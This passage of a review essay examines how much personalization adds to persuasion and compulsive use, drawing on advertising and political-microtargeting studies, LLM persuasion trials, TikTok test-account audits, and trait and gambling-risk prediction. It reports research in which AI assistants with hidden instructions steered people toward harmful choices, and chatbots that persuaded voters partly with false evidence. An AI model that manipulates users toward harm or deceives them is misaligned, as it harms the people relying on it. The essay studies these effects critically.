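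That comparison is misleading because Chen and colleagues counted everyone they lost touch with as still smoking, which is standard practice in such trials. They lost touch with 71% of the people who never rated but only 5% of the most active group. Among people who answered the final survey, about 43% of the non-raters and 28% of the most active raters reported that they had quit, which reverses the order. Successful quitters may have been more willing to reply, so the second comparison isn't trustworthy either.

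For 58% of the users whose responses allowed a check, the message after a low rating was rated higher at least 80% of the time. This suggests that the system responded to low ratings, but most messages were rated highly, so the next one would usually have done better anyway. Chen and colleagues note that the ratings were so high and so similar that the system may have had little to learn from.

### What to compare a fitted message with

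PERSPeCT's missing third group points to a general problem. A message can work better than another because it suits the recipient or because it is better for everyone. Let *e(m, u)* be the effect of message *m* on person *u*. The value of fitting messages to people is

*gain = meanᵤ[maxₘ e(m, u)] − maxₘ[meanᵤ e(m, u)]*

The first term is the average effect when each person gets the message that works best on them. The second is the average effect when everyone gets the single message that works best overall.

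For example, suppose a gym has one advertisement showing a crowded class and another showing a lone runner. The class advertisement gets 6 sign-ups per 1,000 outgoing people and 2 per 1,000 reserved people, while the runner advertisement gets 2 and 6. If the groups are equally large, showing everyone the same advertisement gets 4 sign-ups per 1,000, and showing each group the one that suits it gets 6, or 50% more. A study that compared matched with mismatched advertisements would report 6 against 2, three times as many.

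Now suppose the class advertisement attracts 6 in the first group and 5 in the second, and the runner advertisement attracts 4 and 5.5. Showing everyone the class gets an average of 5.5, and showing each group the advertisement that works best on it gets 5.75, an improvement of less than 5%. The groups still differ in which advertisement works best, but the class does almost as well as the runner in the second group. The formula also assumes that the advertiser knows every effect. If the advertiser predicts the effects poorly, fitted messages can do worse than showing everyone the same one.

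### Psychological targeting in advertising

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, reported some of the largest effects of fitting messages to people. In three field experiments, they showed Facebook advertisements to more than 3.5 million people. They inferred personality from the pages people had liked, using data from earlier users who had taken a personality test, so this method also carried information from some people over to others. Advertisements matched to a person's extraversion or openness to experience got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ones. Few people who see an online advertisement buy anything, so a large relative gain can still mean few extra sales.

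Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field Studies of Psychologically Targeted Ads Face Threats to Internal Validity*, objected that Facebook didn't assign the ads at random. Its software delivers each ad to the audience members who seem most likely to respond. The extraverts who saw one ad could therefore have differed from those who saw the other, and the difference in sales might reflect who saw each ad rather than how well its message fitted them.

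The objection is serious because the experiment can't separate the effect of the personality profile from the effect of Facebook's own system. But the objection doesn't show that personalization is useless, since Facebook's system was also personalizing, based on predicted behaviour instead of personality.

Laboratory tests avoid this problem. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a 2024 study, also led by Matz, in which ChatGPT wrote messages to suit people's psychological profiles. Participants found them more persuasive than unpersonalized messages and offered to pay or donate more. But what people say about a message can differ from what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which chatbots varied their emotional language or apparent personality while asking for donations. These variations changed how much people trusted the chatbots but had no consistent effect on how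 much they gave.

### Political messages

Political microtargeting means choosing messages according to the recipient's characteristics. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, using a method that closely resembles collaborative filtering. They measured how well a set of advertisements worked on one group of Americans and used machine learning to predict which would work best on which kind of person. They then compared targeting based on these predictions with other strategies, such as showing everyone the advertisement that had worked best on that group.

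When all the advertisements concerned the same policy, targeting was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives. Most of this advantage appeared for only one of the two policies the researchers studied. Targeting by more than one characteristic of the recipient added no detectable benefit, so the useful division of people was very coarse. Targeting helped less when the researchers used it to choose which policy to discuss with each person.

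In *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 the demographic and political details of individual participants and had it write a message to each of them on one of four issues. Across 8,587 people, the personalized messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points and messages written without the personal details moved it by 6.2, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.23).

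The results may differ partly because Tappin and colleagues had measured how similar people responded to each advertisement, while GPT-4 had to use traits such as age and politics to predict what would persuade someone. Knowing what a young conservative cares about may not be enough to predict what would change their mind. The generic messages were also already persuasive, which left less room for improvement.

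*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. In the study, 900 people debated a topic online with either another person or GPT-4, and in some debates the opponent received personal details about them, such as age, education and political affiliation. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than human opponents 64% of the time. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites this result to show how potent personalization can be in dialogue.

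But that figure compares GPT-4 that had personal details with a human opponent, so it combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of knowing about the person. Without the details, GPT-4 was not reliably better than people. This hints that the details helped, but a significant result in one condition and a non-significant one in another don't establish a difference between the two. Also, even a chatbot with no background information can adapt during a debate once the person has explained their view.

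The largest study so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues. They tested how well 19 language models persuaded almost 77,000 people in Britain on more than 700 political issues. Further training aimed at persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Personalization added less than one percentage point on average. A study this large can detect an effect that smaller trials would miss, so the result is compatible with Hackenburg and Margetts's null result.

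The methods that worked were mostly the same for everyone. According to an AFP report, Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), chatbots in this study and a companion study usually persuaded people by being polite and offering evidence, and chatbots told not to use facts were much less persuasive. Some of the evidence was false. After a month, about half of the effect remained in Britain and a third in the United States. Myers and Rosenbluth reported in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (2025) that, in the companion study, about one voter in ten in Canada and Poland moved to the candidate the chatbot favoured, compared with one in 25 in the United States.

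Real chatbots already adjust political answers to the user, but only slightly. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit, run just before the November 2026 US elections, in which 160 people asked ChatGPT the same questions with its memory on and off. With memory on, the answers moved a tenth of a standard deviation towards the user's party. The audit did not measure how the answers affected voters. Answers that lean towards what someone already believes may also please them more than they persuade them.

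### Newer trials on donations and advice

Until recently there were few experiments of this kind to compare. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalization. The trials of 2026 haven't settled how much personalization adds. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that language models outperformed people in appeals for donations across levels of personalization, but this advantage doesn't by itself show the effect of personalization.

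*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested 407 people in a fictional scenario about which they had no prior opinions. Half the participants talked to an assistant that related its advice to their interests and background, and half to one that didn't. The assistant was also either warm or neutral. Personal relevance and warmth each made the assistant less persuasive alone, but reinforced each other when combined. Neither detectably changed how much people relied on the assistant's advice. Participants deferred more to an AI assistant than to an expert even without personalization.

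An interaction like this is hard to plan for, because a designer who tested only personal relevance would have concluded that it backfires, but might have concluded the opposite after testing it in an assistant that was already warm.

Manipulation can also lead people to harmful choices without elaborate tailoring to each person. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical choices with an AI assistant. Some assistants had secret instructions to promote a harmful option. In decisions about handling personal conflicts, 42% of choices shifted to a harmful option after people talked to one of these assistants, compared with 13% after they talked to a neutral one. For purchases, the figure was about 60%, compared with either 28% or 36% for the neutral assistant, because the paper's abstract and main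 text disagree.

Giving the assistant a list of established psychological tactics did not change how often people switched. People with low self-esteem were somewhat more likely to make harmful financial choices, but several of the other associations with personal traits were too weak to rule out chance. The conversations were partly personalized, because the assistant could respond to what each person wrote, but its hidden goal caused most of the harm.

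### From political opinions to compulsive use

The universal part of the effect is larger in every experiment that measured both parts reasonably well. It accounts for about three quarters of the effect in the game with two squares and nearly all of it in conversations about politics. The advertising results are too confounded to separate the two parts, and the smoking trial lacked the necessary comparison. Tappin and colleagues found the strongest case for fitting political messages to people, but fitting them to one characteristic was enough.

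Personalization can add more to compulsive gambling or scrolling than to political persuasion. Political messages can rely on evidence that most people find relevant, so tailoring adds little to a good generic message. Most viewers ignore a betting clip, and its effect depends on the few who can't. In the formula, the best common message is therefore weak, and much depends on finding those few people.

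As with the Netflix errors, an average can hide such people, even in a large trial. Suppose a fitted message moved one person in fifty by 20 points more than a generic one did, and had no extra effect on anyone else. The average gain would be 0.4 points. With 4,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 30 points in people's answers, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points, so the researchers would probably find no significant effect.

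Political trials also give the persuader one attempt, usually based on a few demographic facts, while a feed gets hundreds of attempts a day and can learn from each response. Sadasivam and colleagues found that ratings alone worked as well as ratings combined with other data, which suggests that demographic facts are a poor substitute for a record of what someone responded to. A feed can also exploit gamblers without changing their minds, by offering another bet when they are inclined to accept.

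Ethical safeguards keep some of the most relevant people out of experiments. Sabour and colleagues rightly excluded participants whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress, so their results provide little evidence about the people most at risk.

There are reasons to expect that much of what drives compulsive use is universal too. Occasional rewards kept ordinary players on the target square in both versions of the game, and a slot machine pays out unpredictably to everyone. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which giving a chatbot access to earlier conversations had no effect on how appealing users found it or on their social and emotional health, although they came to see it more as a friend. Perhaps the mechanism that keeps people playing is universal, while the subject that first draws them in differs from person to person.

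Researchers could test this without trying to exploit anyone, by switching off personalization for a random half of a group of volunteers and recording how much each half uses the app. They would have to measure the effect on the heaviest users separately, and include enough of those users to do so.

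## Audits with test accounts

Outsiders can open TikTok accounts and control what those accounts do, though they can't switch off personalization inside the app. In a test-account audit, scripted software scrolls through the feed and records each video that appears. Suppose two new accounts have the same declared age, country, device type and hours of use, and differ only in that one lingers on videos about depression. Any difference between their feeds then comes from the lingering or from chance. Running several accounts on each script shows roughly how much chance contributes.

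Older scripts often picked videos by hashtag. Most recent ones use a language model to check the caption, a screenshot or a transcript within seconds, and keep watching if the video is on the chosen topic. Many audits also start by searching for the topic and watching a couple of dozen results, because a new account might otherwise scroll for a long time before reaching anything relevant.

Even accounts that run identical scripts see different videos, so their histories diverge. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, avoided this by copying accounts. They simulated the network traffic that an account's viewing would have produced, which gave new accounts the same history, and found that TikTok treated the copies no differently from the original. This comes close to repeating a trial, which is impossible with a person.

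### Mental-health videos on TikTok

In January 2026, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi of the University of California, Los Angeles, ran 30 new TikTok accounts for a week to find out whether the feed differs between people who look for help and people who express distress (*Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, 2026). On the first day, half of the accounts searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely" and the other half for ones such as "depression help". Each account watched 14 of the results for 10 to 15 seconds each.

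The accounts then scrolled through 40 videos a day, spending about seven seconds on each while a language model judged whether it concerned mental health. Ten accounts watched mental-health videos for another 25 seconds and skipped the rest. Ten did the opposite, and ten watched every video for six to eight seconds. None liked or followed anything. The table shows the shares of the 8,727 videos that the model labelled as concerning mental health and as potentially harmful.

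| Behaviour after the search | First search | Mental health | Potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched mental-health videos longer | Distress | 45% | 27% |
| Watched mental-health videos longer | Help | 45% | 18% |
| Watched everything equally | Distress | 20% | 19% |
| Watched everything equally | Help | 16% | 13% |
| Skipped mental-health videos | Distress | 13% | 12% |
| Skipped mental-health videos | Help | 11% | 9% |

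Spending 25 extra seconds on each video affected volume far more than the wording of the search did. The wording mainly changed the mix, and accounts that had asked for help got less of the potentially harmful material. That material included videos about suicide and self-harm, but more often it was misleading symptom checklists or "good vibes only" messages that dismiss illness.

The finding about the mix is less certain than the one about volume. The paper's appendix gives harm rates for the feed alone, without the search results. For the accounts that watched longer, these rates are 42% after a distress search and 43% after a help search. The two sets of figures can't both be right, because the searches added only 14 videos to about 280, and leaving them out could raise a rate of 27% by only a few points. The lower figures are more plausible, since a rate of 42% would mean almost no supportive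 videos in a feed where 45% concerned mental health.

The labels are only moderately accurate. Jamie and colleagues compared them with one person's labels for 100 videos. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged videos that were correct with the share of relevant videos that were flagged, was 77% for mental health, 65% for potentially harmful videos and 64% for supportive ones. The model flagged every mental-health video in the sample, but 37% of the videos it flagged as mental health were about something else. If that rate held across the feeds, the true share in the feeds with the most mental-health videos would be closer to 28% than 45%. The model's labels also determined what the accounts watched, so TikTok may have been responding partly to an interest in sad-looking videos generally. But these errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 45% and 12%, because the same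 model labelled every feed.

Jamie and colleagues conclude that a single search has a lasting effect, since even accounts that skipped mental-health videos kept seeing some. But every account in the study had made such a search, so there were no accounts without one to compare them with. The 11% might be the usual level on TikTok, as measured by a model that flags too many videos.

They also suggest that the two kinds of search led to similar feeds because their embeddings are close together. They inferred this from the feeds, since they had no access to TikTok's embeddings. The feeds could also have become similar because a week of watching outweighed two searches on the first day.

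### How quickly a feed adapts

In 2021, the Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 automated TikTok accounts. According to *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025), the newspaper found that watch time was central to what the app recommended, and that lingering on problematic videos led the app to show more of them.

*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the speed of this process with 42 accounts in the summer of 2024. The accounts simulated an interest in gaming, food or both. A statistical test for sudden changes found the point at which matching videos became noticeably more common. On average this happened after 66 videos for gaming, 140 for food and 93 for both. In most cases it happened within 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of browsing. Matching videos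 eventually made up 67% of the videos shown to the gaming accounts and 52% of those shown to the food accounts.

Most of the early videos were irrelevant, so the number of informative signals was much smaller. Food videos made up about 3% of the gaming accounts' feeds, or 6% to 8% of what remained after removing the gaming videos. At those rates, a food account would see roughly four to eleven food videos among its first 140. That is closer to the handful of revealing clips in the earlier calculation than to the 53 answers needed to identify a person's exact type.

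These accounts signalled their interests more strongly than most people do, by liking every matching video, rewatching it up to three times and following its creator. The feed might change more slowly for real users who only linger on videos, but they might also see relevant videos sooner if their weakness concerns a common subject.

Matching videos also had fewer likes than the rest, which is what a factor model would predict if the product of the embeddings had begun to outweigh general popularity. Accounts interested in both subjects got more gaming than food, at about 49% against 18%, though they treated the two alike. Baumann and colleagues offer three possible reasons, which they can't separate with their data: other users may engage more with gaming videos, TikTok may have more of them, or its software may classify them more easily.

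### Steering a feed and trying to steer it back

Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, designed software that would learn by trial and error which actions steer a feed towards a chosen topic and mood. It can skip, watch, like, bookmark or repost each video. A language model then scores the next video from 0 to 1 for topic and for sadness, and the software receives a reward:

*reward = 1 − distance / √2*

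The distance is the straight-line distance between the video's two scores and the target's, and is at most √2. If the target is very sad mental-health content, at (1, 1), a cheerful cat video at (0.1, 0.1) gets a reward of 0.10, and a video at (0.9, 0.8) gets 0.84. The software gradually comes to favour actions that lead to higher rewards.

Learning this way takes thousands of videos per topic, and TikTok's bot detection interferes. Le and colleagues therefore tested a fixed rule on TikTok instead, which liked every video that scored above a threshold and skipped the others. After about 100 videos, an account set to like pets had received three times as many pet videos as a control account that only scrolled, and one set to like sports had received twice as many sports videos as the control. An account set to like sad mental-health videos had received twice as many of them as the control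 after 125 videos, and three times as many by the end, even though it skipped the last 50 videos.

An account that liked sad videos on any subject did no better than the control. Le and colleagues guess that TikTok personalizes by topic more than by mood. If so, a user's low mood might affect the feed only through the subjects they watch when they feel that way. But each of these results comes from one account, so chance could have played a large part.

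Some topics don't take over a feed even when an account keeps watching them. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) gave groups of eight accounts an initial interest in one of four disputed subjects. The accounts also watched any cooking videos they came across. Over 15 days, the groups encountered 5,117 videos about US politics, 735 about the flat-earth theory, 126 about vaccines and only 6 about climate change. Cooking came to dominate the feeds of all accounts except those interested in politics.

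Popularity alone doesn't explain the pattern, since hashtags about vaccines and US politics were about equally common. TikTok may limit subjects that attract misinformation, though Pecher and colleagues couldn't confirm this from outside the company. A platform could presumably limit betting or dieting content too, so how far exploitative content spreads depends on the company's rules as well as on what holds people's attention.

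Kaplan and colleagues tested whether TikTok users can undo personalization on three topics, which were cooking, fitness and sports betting. An account went through 200 videos in its feed and watched every one on its topic. Copies of the account then went through another 200 and rejected the topic, either by skipping its videos or by pressing "Not Interested", a button that TikTok hides in the share menu. Both methods reduced the number of videos on the topic, and the button usually worked better. When some of the copies started watching the topic again, it came to dominate many of their feeds once more, though less often for sports betting than for cooking or fitness. Avoiding a topic for 200 videos may therefore do little to protect someone who is trying to give up a habit and lapses.

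### Accounts registered as minors

Audits of minors' accounts test whether a declared age changes what the feed shows. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues, 2025) compared accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 18-year-olds on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Human reviewers judged 7.8% to 15% of the younger accounts' videos to be harmful, compared with 4.7% to 8.3% of the older accounts' videos, depending on the platform and on whether the account made searches. Most of the harmful videos were of low severity, such as insensitive jokes.

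The accounts never liked, followed or rewatched anything, and spent about 20 seconds on each English-language video, so the comparison reflects age more than learned behaviour. Eltaher and colleagues suggest that younger users may engage more with extreme videos, which would lead the software to recommend more of them. The study did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the software could use a new child's age to recommend what worked on other children before the new child had watched anything.

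Xue and colleagues ran ten youth accounts and ten adult accounts on TikTok in Italy and found hardly any difference by age. In the typical account of either group, a language model labelled 2% to 3% of the videos as harmful, but for two of the youth accounts the figures were about 14% and 25%. Because accounts that behave identically can vary this much, researchers who run only one or two accounts per age group could find a large difference by chance. The model's labels were also unreliable. Human reviewers checked a sample of the videos it flagged and judged only 59% of them harmful.

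The results are more alarming when the accounts simulate an interest in a sensitive subject. Eltaher and colleagues describe an Amnesty International audit that used 40 accounts posing as 13-year-olds. After five to six hours, nearly half of the videos shown to the accounts simulating an interest in mental health were potentially harmful.

Advertising gives a clearer example of personalization aimed at minors. In Germany in December 2025, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (*The DSA's Blind Spot*, 2026) ran accounts aged 16 or 17, each paired with an adult account that had the same interest in beauty, fitness or gaming. European Union law bans platforms from using profiles to target advertisements at minors, but the ban covers only advertisements that someone pays the platform to show, so it doesn't apply to paid endorsements by influencers.

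Solarova and colleagues measured profiling as the share of an account's advertisements that matched its interest, minus the share on the same topic among accounts of the same age with other interests. They found no profiling in the formal advertisements shown to minors, but profiling in the influencer and brand promotions shown to minors was five to eight times as strong as in formal advertisements shown to adults. The study had only three minors' accounts, and the one interested in beauty received almost two thirds of the advertisements shown to the three. Still, the contrast suggests that the ordinary recommender can match commercial material to children even when profiling is turned off in the advertising system.

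### Why findings expire

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat two well-known audits, by Boeker and Urman (2022) and Vombatkere and colleagues (2024). The attempt took about nine person-months. One team's published code was missing essential parts, and the link to the other team's code was dead. The papers left out details such as how long to watch a video. Some of the original accounts were set up to show interest in a sports event that had long since ended, and TikTok had changed its web pages so much that the old software no longer worked.

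Mosnar and colleagues therefore had to modify the audit, and ran the new version in early 2025. Earlier studies had found that following a creator affected the feed most and that watching had a weaker effect, similar to liking. In the new audit, watching had the strongest effect. The earlier studies had also found little benefit from watching more than 75% of a video, but watching one four times now had a strong effect. The feeds of two accounts with identical behaviour were 10% alike, compared with 35% in the 2022 audit. About 36% of videos matched the accounts' interests, which was still within the earlier range of 30% to 50%.

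It isn't clear that TikTok's algorithm changed. When Mosnar and colleagues requested the data TikTok held on their accounts, the viewing history was nearly complete, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used only the website. If the recommender never received those actions, following would seem to have little effect. The earlier audits were also flawed, because some accounts watched the videos they were supposed to like for a smaller proportion of their length than the irrelevant ones.

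The choice of measure can also change how large the effect of location appears. Under a strict measure, two videos that share 2 of their 10 hashtags are 20% alike. By this measure, feeds in different countries were mostly about a tenth as similar as feeds within the United States. A looser measure counts two videos as alike if they share any hashtag. By that measure, similarity was about 65% between countries and 80% to 90% within the United States.

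TikTok's defences against bots also bias audits. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of the audit and another 15 afterwards, mostly ones that only watched. It also removed the accounts with no interests, which Baumann and colleagues had planned to use as a baseline. The accounts left at the end of an audit may therefore differ from those removed.

The percentages from any single audit are therefore a poor guide to what TikTok does a year later. The general finding that watching videos on a subject brings more of them is much more reliable, since teams have reached it with different software, on different topics and in different years. Jamie and colleagues' audit also avoids the problem of missing likes, because its accounts signalled interest only through watch time. To tell a change in the algorithm from a change in the available videos, researchers would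 need to run the same audit continuously and publish what it recorded.

### Weakness and the source of the match

A test account has no weakness and cannot be harmed by what it watches, and researchers script the very behaviour they would most like to explain. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts returned to betting videos because the researchers had scripted them to, whereas someone who has given up gambling might resist the videos or go on to place a bet. The audit can therefore measure how the feed responds to a lapse, but not how often the feed causes one. The feeds of people with eating disorders, which researchers have compared with those of other users, do record responses that a script cannot supply.

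More realistic scripts would help with part of this. *PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained software agents on records of real people's behaviour on short-video platforms and found that the agents' feeds narrowed markedly over time. Agents trained on vulnerable people's records might stop, skip and return to a subject much as those people do, but the agents still couldn't be harmed.

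Audits also can't isolate the effect of collaborative filtering. If a test account lingers on diet clips and then receives more of them, collaborative filtering could be the cause, but so could software that ignores other users and matches captions, sounds and images. Audits mostly count videos on the chosen topic, and either method would raise that count.

Collaborative filtering and content matching should give different recommendations when videos share an audience but little else. If people who watch model railways also tend to watch baking, collaborative filtering should recommend baking to a new account that has watched only railways, while content matching should not. The reverse is true of a newly uploaded railway video, which content matching should recommend but collaborative filtering should not, because nobody has watched it yet. Researchers could test both cases with harmless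 subjects, but they would first need records from real users to find out which audiences overlap.

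## Records of real users, company documents and court findings

Collaborative filtering can carry what exploits some users over to others only if records of behaviour contain traces of people's weaknesses. Test accounts have no weaknesses, so they can't show whether such traces exist, but researchers have been looking for them in real people's records since the early 2010s.

### Traits in a table of Likes

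*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook profiles and taken psychological tests. The researchers built a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 things they had liked, such as bands, films and slogans. A cell held 1 if the volunteer had liked the item and 0 otherwise. The volunteers had about 170 Likes each, so more than 99% of the cells were zeros.

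The researchers then factorized this table, much as the Netflix contestants factorized theirs, and kept 100 numbers for each user. A second step related those numbers to what they knew about the volunteers. For age, for example, they fitted

*age = α + β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ + … + β₁₀₀c₁₀₀*

where the *c*'s are a user's 100 numbers and the other letters are constants. For traits with two values they used logistic regression. They measured accuracy by taking one person from each of two groups and checking how often the model could tell which was which. Guessing would be right half the time.

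| Distinction | Pairs told apart correctly |
|---|---|
| African American or white | 95% |
| Male or female | 93% |
| Gay or straight (men) | 88% |
| Democrat or Republican | 85% |
| Relationship status, and use of cigarettes, alcohol or drugs | 65% to 73% |
| Parents separated before the user was 21, or not | 60% |

The traits closest to vulnerabilities were harder to predict than demographic ones. The figures for substance use also come from much smaller groups of about 850 to 1,200 people. For satisfaction with life, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.17, so the Likes explained about 3% of the variation. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that this is because Likes build up over a long period, while answers to a happiness questionnaire partly reflect the mood of the day. If they are right, such a record captures lasting traits better than passing states.

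The predictions rarely relied on obvious Likes. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model had to combine many weak clues, such as a Like for Britney Spears. Liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence. Someone who avoids pages about gambling or dieting may therefore still reveal an interest in them through other Likes.

A recommender needs only the first of the two steps, because the second, the regression, just gives a name such as "smoker" to a pattern in the 100 numbers.

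### How accuracy grows with the record

Kosinski and colleagues also tested how many Likes the predictions needed, using 500 people who had at least 300 Likes each. Predictions from a single Like chosen at random were better than guessing, and each further Like improved them less than the one before.

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), by Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, compared personality predictions from Facebook Likes with the judgments of people who knew the user. The 86,220 volunteers filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. Predictions from Likes correlated with the volunteers' own answers at 0.56, and their Facebook friends' judgments at 0.49. According to Stanford University's *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends*, the model needed 10 Likes to be more accurate than a work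 colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes.

The comparison somewhat favors the computer, because the friends answered only ten questions about each volunteer, while the researchers had fitted the model to predict the long questionnaire. The volunteers' own answers are also an imperfect standard. But the model also predicted some outcomes outside the questionnaire, including substance use, better than the friends did, and it predicted a few of these better than the volunteers' own ratings did.

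A Like is a deliberate public act, and people made a few hundred of them over years, whereas a short-video app collects a few hundred responses in a day, most of them involuntary. Nobody can convert Likes into seconds of viewing, so the figure of ten Likes doesn't translate to ten videos. These studies are also more than a decade old, and current models can use the order and timing of actions, which a table of Likes leaves out.

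### Gambling trouble in the first week

Gambling companies hold records that relate much more directly to the weakness in question. Auer and Griffiths (2023), in *Predicting High-Risk Gambling Based on the First Seven Days of Gambling Activity*, studied 37,986 people who had opened accounts with a European online casino. They summarised each customer's first seven days in 13 measures, such as number of deposits and session length, and added age and sex. They used this data to try to predict whether the casino's monitoring software would rate the customer as high-risk within 90 days. The software gave 7.3% of the customers that rating on at least one day.

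In their first week, customers who later became high-risk made an average of 7.5 deposits totalling €809, compared with 0.9 deposits totalling €33 for the rest. A model trained on the records of four fifths of the customers could sort the others after that first week, ranking a future high-risk customer above one who did not become high-risk 89% of the time.

That figure overstates how much the first week revealed about harm. The software's rating depends on deposits, losses and time spent gambling, which were also the model's inputs. The rating covers up to six months of past behaviour, so a rating on the eighth day would rest almost entirely on the week the model used. In one passage of the paper, the period of "future" ratings starts on the eighth day. In another it starts on the day after registration, in which case some of those ratings fell inside the first week. Auer and Griffiths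 acknowledge that the overlap between the measures explains why their result was better than those of similar studies.

The rating also measures heavy spending more than distress. It flagged 14% of customers aged 39 to 55 but only 1% of the youngest group, although surveys in Finland and Sweden have found more gambling harm or new gambling problems among young adults. Auer and Griffiths point out that losses an older person can afford may hurt a young person with little income.

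Models do less well at predicting what gamblers report about themselves. *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field*, the plan for a review of such research, describes a study in which Auer and Griffiths matched casino records with questionnaires about gambling problems. Their two models scored 73% and 67% on the same ranking test.

*Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors* (Heirene, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for 1,470 customers of two Australian betting sites. The models used 30 days of account data to predict who would score 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a standard questionnaire on which that score indicates severe problems. Given one customer who scored 8 or more and one who scored lower, the models ranked the first as higher risk about 75% of the time. Using six months of data did not improve this.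 The most useful predictors were age, the number of deposits per active day, the average stake and the number of days since the last bet.

The 30 days in the study were those before the survey, not the first 30 days of each account. The study therefore doesn't quite support the suggestion in the University of Sydney's summary that bookmakers could use such models soon after a customer registers. Someone who has been betting for years may have settled into a pattern that a newcomer hasn't yet developed.

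According to the same summary, the models identified 65% to 76% of the high-risk customers, but only 33% to 50% of the people they flagged were actually high-risk. If a bookmaker closed the account of everyone flagged, at least half of the people it shut out would not have severe problems. The same error rate would hardly matter to a bookmaker using the models to decide who gets free bets.

Adding customers' answers to one question, about how satisfied they were with their gambling, raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from about 75% to 84%. This improved the predictions more than five further months of records did. The account records showed in detail what people did, but less about whether they were happy doing it. Brown describes this gap between behaviour and considered wishes, and here its size can be measured.

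These models apply patterns from earlier customers' records to other people. They don't recommend anything, and researchers chose their measures and supplied the labels showing which customers had problems. But a recommender trained on the same deposits and stakes could find the same pattern if that pattern helped to predict the next bet.

### Predictors that fail on patients

Good results in a study of mental illness may not carry over to the clinic. Confirmed diagnoses are hard to obtain, so researchers often use characteristic online behaviour as a substitute. Strümke and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Ernala and colleagues, which found that models built on such substitutes had poor external validity, meaning they did badly on people outside the original data. Ernala and colleagues warned against using them for clinical decisions.

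A model might learn to recognise people who write publicly about having depression. They could differ from other patients in age, openness and how much they post, and the model might be detecting any of these.

This is a good reason to doubt claims that a platform can diagnose its users, but a weaker reason to doubt that its feed can exploit them. A recommender trains on the same response it has to predict, such as watch time, and constantly gets new examples from the people it serves. It doesn't need to identify who is ill. A pattern that picks out both depressed people and people who merely enjoy sad songs could still raise viewing, even though it would be useless to a psychiatrist.

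### What people with eating disorders saw on TikTok

Data donation can show what a platform delivers to people with a known vulnerability. TikTok users can download a list of the videos they have been shown and give it to researchers. Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, obtained records of 1.03 million videos delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 healthy people, or about 11,000 videos per person. Three quarters of the patients had anorexia. (The lead researcher, Scott Griffiths, isn't the Griffiths of the gambling studies.)

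The researchers identified four kinds of video related to eating disorders. Three are common on the platform and concern appearance, dieting and exercise. The fourth, which they call toxic, resembles "pro-anorexia" material that presents the illness as a goal. They then compared how likely each group of users was to receive such videos and how likely each was to press "like".

*How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, a newsletter article, reports that people with eating disorders were 335% more likely than the healthy group to receive dieting videos, or a little over four times as likely. They were also 146% more likely to receive videos about appearance and 142% more likely to receive videos about exercise. They were 4,343% more likely to receive toxic videos, or about 44 times as likely, though a ratio that large usually means the comparison group saw almost none.

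People with and without eating disorders differed much less in what they liked than in what they were shown. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026), a later review of the field, describes people with eating disorders as only slightly more likely to engage actively with dieting videos but much more likely to be shown them. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they spent on TikTok, although those with eating disorders found it much harder to stop. Heavier use therefore can't explain the extra dieting videos.

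The review infers that the feed was responding to passive signals such as watch time. That is plausible, since Jamie and colleagues' test accounts changed their feeds just by lingering on videos. But the study compared likes in the donated records and did not measure the role of watch time.

### Transfer, or the person's own history

Collaborative filtering would produce this pattern if earlier users with similar histories had watched dieting videos to the end. The newsletter makes the stronger claim that the algorithms target vulnerable young women.

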